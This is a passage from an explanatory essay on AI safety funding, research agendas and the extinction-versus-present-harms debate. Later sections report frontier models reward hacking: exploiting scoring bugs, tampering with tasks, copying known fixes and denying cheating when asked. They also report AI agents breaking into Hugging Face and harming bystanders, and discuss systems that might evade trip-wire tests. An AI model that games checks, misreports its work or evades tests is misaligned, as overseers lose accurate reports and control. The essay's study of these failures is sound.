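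One of Karnofsky's reservations was that he might be in an "echo chamber", with his closest advisers and the effective altruism community reinforcing his views. To test those views, his team asked to speak to 35 AI researchers, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and spoke to 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected. But this is weak evidence that the critics were wrong, because most of the 25 had given the question little thought, and a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk.

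80,000 Hours reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, co-founder Benjamin Todd recalls that the organisation first focused on global health, but its search for big, solvable and neglected problems led it to pandemics and AI. Those two have been its top issues since 2016.

### Funding and rankings in 2026

The field is no longer short of money in the way Karnofsky described. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

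The table combines Coefficient's own figures with estimates for other funders from the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026). Many of these are best guesses, and some money may appear twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
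| OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

On these figures, the six funders' total giving more than triples to about $1.75 billion, while Coefficient's share falls from about 72% to 57%. If nothing else had changed, the three-factor method would imply that an extra dollar now does less than a third as much good as it did a year earlier.

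Coefficient sees the problem as more urgent than it was in 2016 because many experts now expect transformative AI sooner. It also expects much more money to arrive, and argues that a dollar today is worth more to organisations than a dollar in two years because they need time to hire and plan. Both claims could be true, but neither is an estimate of how much more of the problem an extra 1% of resources would solve.

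The expected money would come largely from AI companies. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, investors valued it at $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and charities working on poverty and animal welfare are also preparing to ask for donations.

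Funding may already be less scarce than organisations that can use it. EA Funds, which collects donations for effective altruist causes, says the field now lacks organisations that can hire people and run projects. It is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a new fund for early-stage AI projects. The old fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, about a tenth of what Coefficient committed in August 2026.

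In June 2025, 80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list of the world's most pressing problems (*Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, 2025). When Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced the list in January 2026, power-seeking AI systems still ranked first, followed by extreme concentration of power and engineered pandemics. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on many other risks.

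On 80,000 Hours' scoring table, 1,000 full-time workers would give AI safety a neglectedness score of 6, but annual funding of $1 billion would give it a 4. 80,000 Hours' rule is to use the lower score. The true score may lie between the two, since some of Coefficient's commitments cover several years and annual funding may therefore be below $1 billion. AI safety still gets far less funding than global health, which receives about $300 billion a year by 80,000 Hours' figures. The growth of the field matters more for comparisons with smaller problems, including other risks from AI.

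### How grants reach research agendas

A funder's ranking affects research most directly through calls for proposals, which describe the work it wants to fund. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, from 2025, offered about $40 million over five months for technical work. Open Philanthropy drew up a list of research areas for the call with its technical advisers. Researchers could choose among these areas and propose their own methods, but they could see from the list which questions were likely to attract money.

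A later Coefficient call for work on AI governance typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, according to *Request for Proposals*, a notice on an effective altruism site. The call's text, which Longterm Wiki preserves, names the "permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity by misaligned AI" as a possible extreme risk. A lawyer who studies unfair automated decisions could apply, but would have to connect the work to catastrophe.

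These calls reach beyond effective altruism. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* told its academics about a Schmidt Sciences call offering $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models. Three of them had already won $500,000 from Schmidt for AI safety research. AI companies also issue lists of research topics. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's training service and suggests topics such as making models better at cyberdefence without making them better at attack.

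Funders also pay to train people. In 2016 Karnofsky planned fellowships to produce more researchers who understood both AI and its risks. EA Funds now says the field has well-developed ways of finding talent, including fellowships, courses and research programmes. A fellowship can have a longer effect than a research grant, because someone who spends a year learning to test models for deception may keep working on deception for a decade.

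New institutes commit money and staff to an agenda for years. Coefficient made its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, for rigorous alignment research. It also gave an initial $10 million to Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians, approving the grant 12 days after the first conversation. Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. In September, Coefficient launched Project Tailwind to find founders for more organisations.

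This speed comes partly from giving individual grantmakers more authority. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. That suits a funder that expects transformative AI within a few years, but it leaves fewer chances for someone with different assumptions to object.

### Who decides what counts as a safety problem

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton University studied how the AI safety field produces knowledge. Their paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (circulated in 2023, published in 2024), examines online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared beliefs about what is worth knowing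 and how to find it. They also argue that recruitment and research reinforce each other.

A student might choose AI safety after reading the 80,000 Hours list, learn the subject on a fellowship that Coefficient pays for, post results on a forum where former fellows judge them, and a few years later advise Coefficient on what to fund. That student would never have had to persuade anyone who started from different premises. According to Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, in its description of the research, members of the community have also moved into technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives their ideas continuing influence over public debate about AI.

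AI safety researchers train one another, review one another's grants and share assumptions. This doesn't show that their ranking of problems is wrong, since cancer researchers do the same. But cancer researchers can check their work against patient outcomes, whereas nobody can observe whether a research programme prevented an extinction. AI safety therefore relies more on its members' judgement, and it matters more if they all learned that judgement in the same place. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by working outside universities, researchers avoided some of academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

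A single funder's beliefs can exclude whole subjects. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* says that unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe, and so limits its search to projects that might delay or avert it. This rules out even excellent work on biased medical software. If there were many small funders with different beliefs, some might fund what others exclude, but Coefficient alone accounts for more than half of the expected giving in the table above.

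Other critics worry about where the money comes from. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Austin Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that both Moskovitz and Tallinn depend heavily on the value of AI companies. If so, a crash in that value would cut safety budgets, and a successful campaign to halt AI development might too.

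The funders reply that they stepped in because others wouldn't. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He thinks governments move too slowly to build this expertise and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He sees philanthropy as well suited to causes with a strong ethical argument but no majority of voters or paying customers behind them. He also says Coefficient's early bets have proved right. When AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July 2026, OpenAI turned to Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach.

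That is good evidence that someone needed to fund research on AI systems that misbehave. It is weaker evidence for ranking extinction above other harms, since the breach killed nobody and the expertise would be useful even if extinction were very unlikely. Neglect can't settle that ranking, because some work on present harms is also short of money. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) reports that the fund, which supports groups working on issues such as migration and consumer rights, distributed €2.4 million of new money in 2025 and received a record 325 proposals. Other funders, including governments and universities, also pay for some of this work. Coefficient set aside $10–30 million in 2026 for research and policy on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State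 University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). That is at most 3% of what it expected to commit to AI safety that year, so the case for the difference has to rest on scale and tractability.

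## "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the choice of problems that can be studied now

Karnofsky made AI a priority for Open Philanthropy in May 2016, partly because researchers had described technical problems they could start on immediately. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the best-known list of such problems, came out the following month. AI safety was then associated with superintelligence, but the paper proposed experiments that a graduate student could run, mostly on programs too weak to harm anyone.

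### The 2015 open letter

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico and then published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). According to Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), the letter argued that rapid progress made it timely to study how to make AI robust and beneficial, as well as more capable. It doesn't mention extinction. More than 8,000 people signed it, including Yann LeCun, who then led Facebook's AI laboratory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. The two have since disagreed on most questions about AI risk. Four days after the letter came out, Elon Musk announced $10 million for research grants to put it into practice, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

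Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) divide research problems into a short-term and a long-term list. The short-term list covers unemployment, legal liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, as well as four areas of computer science: verification (did I build the system right?), validity (did I build the right system?), security against manipulation, and control (if I built it wrong, can I fix it?). The long-term list, for systems that might surpass people at most mental tasks, uses the same four headings. Under "control", a short-term question is how a driverless car should hand over to its driver, and a long-term question is how to build a system that lets people switch it off even though this would stop it from finishing its task.

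Russell and colleagues argued that a non-negligible probability of such systems was enough to justify a modest investment, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. They didn't claim that the systems were coming soon. Someone who cared only about driverless cars could sign the same letter as someone who feared superintelligence, since neither had to say which problem should take priority.

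### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) focused on accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of AI systems. The six researchers, who worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, thought that accidents could be discussed without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

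"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot's designer might give it the wrong objective, which leads to side effects and reward hacking. The designer might know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, which is the problem of scalable oversight. Or the robot might have the right objective but do harm while it is learning (the problem of safe exploration) or when it is in an unfamiliar place (the problem of distributional shift).

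A robot rewarded only for moving a box will knock over a vase in its way, which is called a side effect. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but an office contains too many fragile things to list. Penalising every change to the surroundings would be more general, but the robot would then try to stop people from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, though suddenly doing nothing is dangerous for a robot carrying a heavy box. To test such ideas, Amodei and colleagues proposed a simulated world in which a program has to move a block past many vases. The vases would be in new places each time, and nobody would tell the program to avoid them. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of simple simulated worlds from 2017, includes a similar test in which, according to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*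 (2021), the program has to get from one place to another without changing its surroundings irreversibly.

Reward hacking means getting the reward without doing the job. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for cleaning up messes can make more of them. If the designer measures cleaning by how much bleach the robot uses, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes testing whether a program still pursues the real goal when given a "delusion box", which lets it distort its own perceptions so that it seems to be doing well.

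Someone who spent hours inspecting the office might judge the robot's work best, but nobody can do that after every attempt. Researchers working on scalable oversight look for ways to train a system well when good feedback is scarce. In the simplest experiment, a program learns to balance a pole but sees its reward in only 10% of its attempts. Researchers check whether it learns nearly as fast as a program that always sees its reward. The next step would be to try the same with Atari video games.

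A robot that learns by trial and error must try new things, but some, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, are too dangerous. Safe exploration is the problem of learning without such disasters. Programmers can forbid the dangers they foresee, but they will miss some. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a person who wants to learn about tigers can tell that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. They proposed a set of simulated worlds with many kinds of traps, patterned enough that a clever program could predict and avoid them.

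Distributional shift occurs when a system operates in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. A robot trained in factories might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office dog with soap. This is most dangerous when the system doesn't detect the change. Speech-recognition systems of the time made many mistakes with noisy or accented speech but usually assigned high confidence to their transcriptions. One proposed experiment was to train a system on standard recordings, test it on harder ones, and see whether its confidence fell along with its accuracy.

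### The bet on weak systems

None of these experiments involves a system that could threaten humanity. They help prevent extinction only if what researchers learn from weak systems carries over to strong ones. Amodei and colleagues expected that it would, because they thought the accidents had general causes. For example, designers often can't measure exactly what they want, and a rough measure becomes less reliable the harder a system optimises for it. Amodei and colleagues expected such problems to become more important as AI systems gained autonomy and worked in more complex surroundings.

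The value of experiments on weak systems depends heavily on how likely the resulting methods are to work on a superintelligence. Suppose, hypothetically, that working directly on the control of superintelligence has a 1% chance of producing a useful method, because nobody can test the ideas. Experiments on weak systems have a 50% chance of producing a method that works on those systems, and such a method has a 10% chance of also working on a superintelligence. The experiments then have a 5% chance of helping, five times that of the direct approach. If the 10% chance were only 1%, the experiments would have a 0.5% chance of helping, half that of the direct approach.

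*Big Picture AI Safety*, which reports interviews with 17 experts in 2023 and 2024, includes a similar argument about language models. Two of the experts thought researchers should focus on the possibility that human-level AI will resemble these models, regardless of how likely that is, because nobody can study a design that doesn't exist yet. Another, Daniel Filan, warned that people had recently expected general AI to look like the Go-playing program AlphaGo because that was the latest breakthrough.

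Strong systems might also fail in ways that weak ones can't. Amodei and colleagues suggest that designers could deliberately leave a loophole as a "trip wire" and stop any system that exploits it. But they note that a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trap, avoid it and do something less obvious. A test on a weak program would never reveal this flaw. Choosing problems because they suit experiments also makes researchers less likely to work on problems that are hard to recognise, which particularly concern the researcher Wei Dai.

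### What the accident framing left out

An accident, in this sense, is a system's failure to do what its designer intended. If an employer wanted the robot to film staff secretly and it did, that would not be an accident. The framing therefore excludes misuse. It also takes the designer's goals as given, which leaves out the questions of whose goals a system should serve and who gains power from it. The 2015 priorities came closer to those questions by including weapons, privacy and the distribution of income.

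Amodei and colleagues listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related subjects that their paper left out, and called research on them urgent and promising. But the paper had "AI safety" in its title, and a student who learned the subject from it would have learned five problems about machines behaving in ways their designers did not intend. As *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes, a later agenda by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined safety more broadly, to include monitoring and effects on society.

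A technical agenda may not reveal what its writers consider most important. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks explained that he and his colleagues had written *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) for academics, many of whom wouldn't have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. He then presented many of the same research areas as ways to reduce that risk. Two of his three co-authors on the paper, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also helped write *Concrete Problems*.

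### Critch's ranking

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored established research areas out of 10 on how much they would help to prevent extinction or outcomes at least as bad. Relying on his own judgement, he gave some of the field's most popular subjects the lowest scores.

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (making AI decisions understandable to people) | 8 | 6 |
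| Accountability | 8 | 7 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 5 |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 4 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of how agents make decisions) | 3 | 8 |
| Learning by several AI systems together | 2 | 4 |
| Robustness to distributional shift | 1 | 3 |
| Preference learning (learning what people want) | 1 | 1 |

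Two of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) appear here, with scores of 4 and 1. Preference learning is closely related to a third, scalable oversight. Fairness, which usually belongs to AI ethics, scores well above distributional shift and preference learning.

Critch thought that companies would work on robustness and preference learning anyway, because they need reliable products that people want to use. In his view, more research in these areas would mainly help them release powerful systems sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on rules. He gave higher scores to research that could make good rules possible. For example, if researchers have shown how to make an AI system's decisions understandable, a company can't easily tell a regulator that doing so is impossible.

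He also thought that alignment research concentrated too much on one person using one AI system. He expected the hardest risks to come from many people and many systems interacting. For example, if every company had an AI system that faithfully followed its instructions, and they all used these systems to compete too fast for any government to keep up, society might lose control even though no system was misaligned with its user.

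Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, disagreed with Critch in the comments. Critch assumed that companies release a system once it reaches a certain level of reliability, so better research only brings the release forward. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, in which case better research would also make the released systems more reliable. Critch replied that reliability matters so much that he could roughly treat it as the only factor. Christiano also thought alignment research had a direct benefit, because if highly capable systems might try to do things nobody wants, giving developers more control over what those systems try to do reduces the danger.

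Critch was right that preference learning would attract commercial interest, since companies later used it to train their chatbots. This supports his low score for neglect, but it doesn't show that the research was unhelpful, because nobody knows how safe the chatbots would have been without it.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used data to examine a related worry. If models get better at a safety test simply by becoming more capable, a company can train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety. They call this "safetywashing".

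Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and medical questions. They calculated a single capability score for each model, using the combination of test results that captured the most variation between models (about 71%). They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they have no consistent relationship, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers counted anything below 40% as low.

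| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in scalable oversight research | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | RMS calibration error | 20.1% (with accuracy) |
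| Refusing harmful requests despite users' tricks | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests largely tracked general capability. A company couldn't improve its scores on the main tests of bias, resistance to users' tricks and calibration just by building a more capable model. The same was true of the sycophancy and weapons tests, on which a more capable model would probably do worse.

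The result could depend on the choice of measure. The Brier score, another common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also rewards a model for being right more often. A researcher who used it to compare systems in the 2016 speech experiment could mistake better transcription for better detection of transcription errors.

A high correlation suggests that a property will improve without much help from safety researchers, who could do more good elsewhere, though the property may still be important. A test with a low correlation isn't necessarily useful. The models in the study are far weaker than those of 2026, and the patterns might not hold for systems that can recognise when they are being tested.

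Ren and colleagues concluded that "alignment theory", which reasons from large future risks down to research problems, is a counterproductive guide for machine learning. The correlations don't establish this, because they show only that several tests are poor measures of safety, and the concerns behind those tests could still be correct. Their warning that researchers may describe ordinary capabilities work as safety research to win grants is more persuasive, and much more grant money is available now than in 2024.

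### The five problems in 2025 and 2026

Reward hacking is now common in the most capable models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how models from several developers exploited bugs in scoring code or tampered with the set-up of a task instead of solving it. METR found that the models could identify this behaviour as contrary to what users wanted, and that they disavowed cheating when asked about it.

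*Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) examines a form of reward hacking in which coding models look for the answer instead of working it out. Researchers often test these models by asking them to fix a known fault in an old version of a software project. They usually build the test by copying the whole project and reverting it to the earlier date, which can leave the real fix somewhere in the files. A model that finds and copies the fix earns the same reward as one that solves the problem.

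Asking models not to cheat may not help. In one test in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original instructions and 95% with an added request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. MIRI also describes a harmless case at OpenAI, where a system that scored answers during training favoured those that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so models learned to mention them. OpenAI then trained new models on some of these answers, which strengthened the habit. Amodei and colleagues had described a similar feedback loop in 2016, in which a program shows popular advertisements in larger type, which makes them more popular.

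*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) is the most direct test of the bet on studying weak systems. It adapted the 2017 gridworlds for language models, which are a very different kind of AI from the simple programs studied earlier. The language models also hacked their rewards, and further training by trial and error didn't correct this.

Solutions have carried over less well. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that training a small OpenAI model to have a particular character, based on rules or values, did not prevent reward hacking. The cleaning robot's designer has to worry that the robot doesn't know what people want, but the models METR tested knew and cheated anyway, so better understanding alone won't be enough to stop them.

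There is also evidence of other problems on the list. Training on human feedback has made models more convincing without making them correct more often, which is a failure of oversight. In the July 2026 break-ins, Anthropic's models harmed bystanders while carrying out an assigned task, as the robot does when it breaks the vase. The mismatch between their instructions and their real surroundings also resembles distributional shift. Safe exploration has been less prominent, perhaps because language models do much of their trial and error inside software, where mistakes usually do little harm. Safe exploration would matter more for a system that was still learning while it ran a power grid.

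## Public warnings of extinction in 2023 and 2026, and whether they distract

Dario Amodei and colleagues left superintelligence out of their 2016 paper because they thought it could make the discussion speculative. By 2023, some of the best-known AI researchers, including Amodei, who by then ran Anthropic, were telling the public that AI might kill everyone. Critics replied that such warnings distract people from the harms AI already causes. The argument resurfaced in September 2026, when a researcher's resignation post drew more than 100 million views.

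### The pause letter and the one-sentence statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023, followed the 2015 open letter and demanded far more. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree to one quickly. The laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules.

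The signatories asked whether machines should flood the media with propaganda, whether people should automate away all jobs, and whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. The word "extinction" doesn't appear in the text. Their other demands included new regulators, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for the harm AI does and public money for safety research.

By 5 May, 27,565 people had signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Critch, Häggström, Tallinn and the executive director of MIRI also signed. The signatories quoted OpenAI's view that companies might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models. They said that point had come, but no leading company paused.

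On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Dan Hendrycks directs, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei also signed, though none of them was a prominent signatory of the pause letter. Meta's leaders did not sign.

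Signing committed the companies to little, because the sentence makes no specific demand. The organisers kept it short on purpose. They explained in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. According to *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the release, they also hoped to bring extinction into the "Overton window", the range of views that people can express without seeming extreme.

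Hendrycks said the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war was about preparation. Most people had not thought about pandemics before COVID-19, and he wanted institutions in place before AI caught the world off guard. Countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and he thought AI needed the same level of effort. He added that governments should also deal with immediate risks such as misinformation.

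The sentence doesn't define "priority". Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but incomparably bad could sign it, and so could someone who expects extinction within 10 years. Neither would have to agree that the next dollar should go to AI rather than pandemics.

### The critics' case

The first footnote of the pause letter cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models, as evidence that AI poses profound risks. Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote the paper, distanced themselves from the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's demands, including watermarks, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these demands, made the technology seem more capable than it was, and shifted responsibility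 from companies to their products.

Gebru and colleagues listed harms already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media were spreading, and power was passing to a few firms. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. They also wanted a say for the people AI already affects, such as artists, gig workers and migrants who face automated border controls.

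Their complaint that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms was overstated, because its signatories had asked for liability for harm caused by AI and raised concerns about propaganda and job losses. But the letter did not mention the workers who filter disturbing outputs or the artists whose work companies use. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four critics, told Reuters that nobody had explained what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes her as calling the neglect of active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". The article notes that Musk's foundation is a major donor to the Future of Life Institute.

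In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres looked for the ideas behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any mental task. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want people to enhance themselves through technology, and Gebru and Torres trace transhumanist ideas to early twentieth-century eugenicists. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper by Jaiswal (2025), they studied the writings of leading figures, journalists' reports about funding, and histories of eugenics.

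Gebru and Torres argue that, besides sharing a history, members of the seven movements expect technology to bring either paradise or doom, often put great weight on IQ, and receive money from some of the same billionaires. On this account, promising that AGI will solve every problem and warning that it will kill everyone are "two sides of the same coin", because both make AGI seem enormously important. The warnings also let a company present itself as humanity's protector while it releases unsafe products. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, describes this as using the language of safety to evade accountability.

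This history doesn't show whether AI might kill everyone, because a belief with ugly origins can still be true. The TESCREAL label also covers people with opposite aims, such as MIRI, which wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and the founders of companies that are trying to build it. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label explains anything. Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone working on AGI holds TESCREAL views.

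Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on the history. Engineers can test software that reads X-rays because they know what it is for, but nobody can design suitable tests for a system with no defined purpose, according to the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for specific tasks.

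In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. They take long-term risks seriously but object to how longtermists rank them. In their view, people who treat superintelligence as inevitable argue about how to align it and forget to ask whether anyone should build it. They argue that probabilities of extinction are personal judgements about something that has never happened, though they look like measured frequencies, such as those of coin tosses. Because everyone agrees that extinction is bad, they add, a focus on it seems neutral, though it favours harms that are easy to count over violations of dignity or rights.

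Loi and colleagues also suspect that longtermists overlook dangers with long causal chains. For example, human rights violations might weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against a threat to everyone's survival. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as one through misaligned AI, though they acknowledge that the suspected bias needs more research.

These objections are strongest against the argument from vast stakes. Loi and colleagues think real dialogue is impossible while calculations about future generations dominate. The argument based on the risk to people alive now doesn't use those calculations. Irving's estimate of 50% may be badly wrong, but someone who believed it wouldn't have to accept longtermism to make preventing extinction the top priority.

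Loi and colleagues add that extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies, because their profits are safe if AI stays controllable and won't matter if it doesn't. This argument is plausible for a general statement of concern, but much less so for a demand to stop training new models.

### What the distraction argument claims

In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes them as calling fearmongering about existential risks "not constructive". In October, the campaigner Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts "the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

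People who make the distraction argument may mean that warnings of extinction make the public worry less about present harms, take money from work on those harms, or lead governments to regulate the wrong things. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a foundation could, for example, move its whole budget from work on bias to work on extinction risk without the public becoming any less worried about bias.

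Testing any of these claims also requires some idea of what would have happened without the warnings. People who read about extinction might otherwise have read about biased algorithms, or about something unrelated to AI.

### Experiments on public concern

The best evidence on public attention comes from three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, they divided participants into four groups. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group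 read no headlines.

The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Depending on the study, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within 10 years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how reading about extinction changed these ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

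| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
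| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines about extinction distracted people, the changes in their ratings of immediate harm should be negative. Six of the seven changes are positive, though only one of these is significant. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance. It didn't recur in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate more statements. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity might also rate the impact of biased hiring lower by comparison without caring about it less.

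Participants in Study 3 thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated both as having about equal impact. Since human extinction would be far worse than widespread bias, this suggests that a scale from 1 to 10 poorly measures how much worse one outcome is than another.

The experiments tested one short exposure to five headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also raise all their ratings at once, whereas a foundation with a limited budget or a parliament with limited time has to choose. The results therefore don't show whether warnings of extinction shift funding or legislation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, contrasting the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that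 influential policy agendas can hide documented harms.

Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present ones.

### Attention, money and law since 2023

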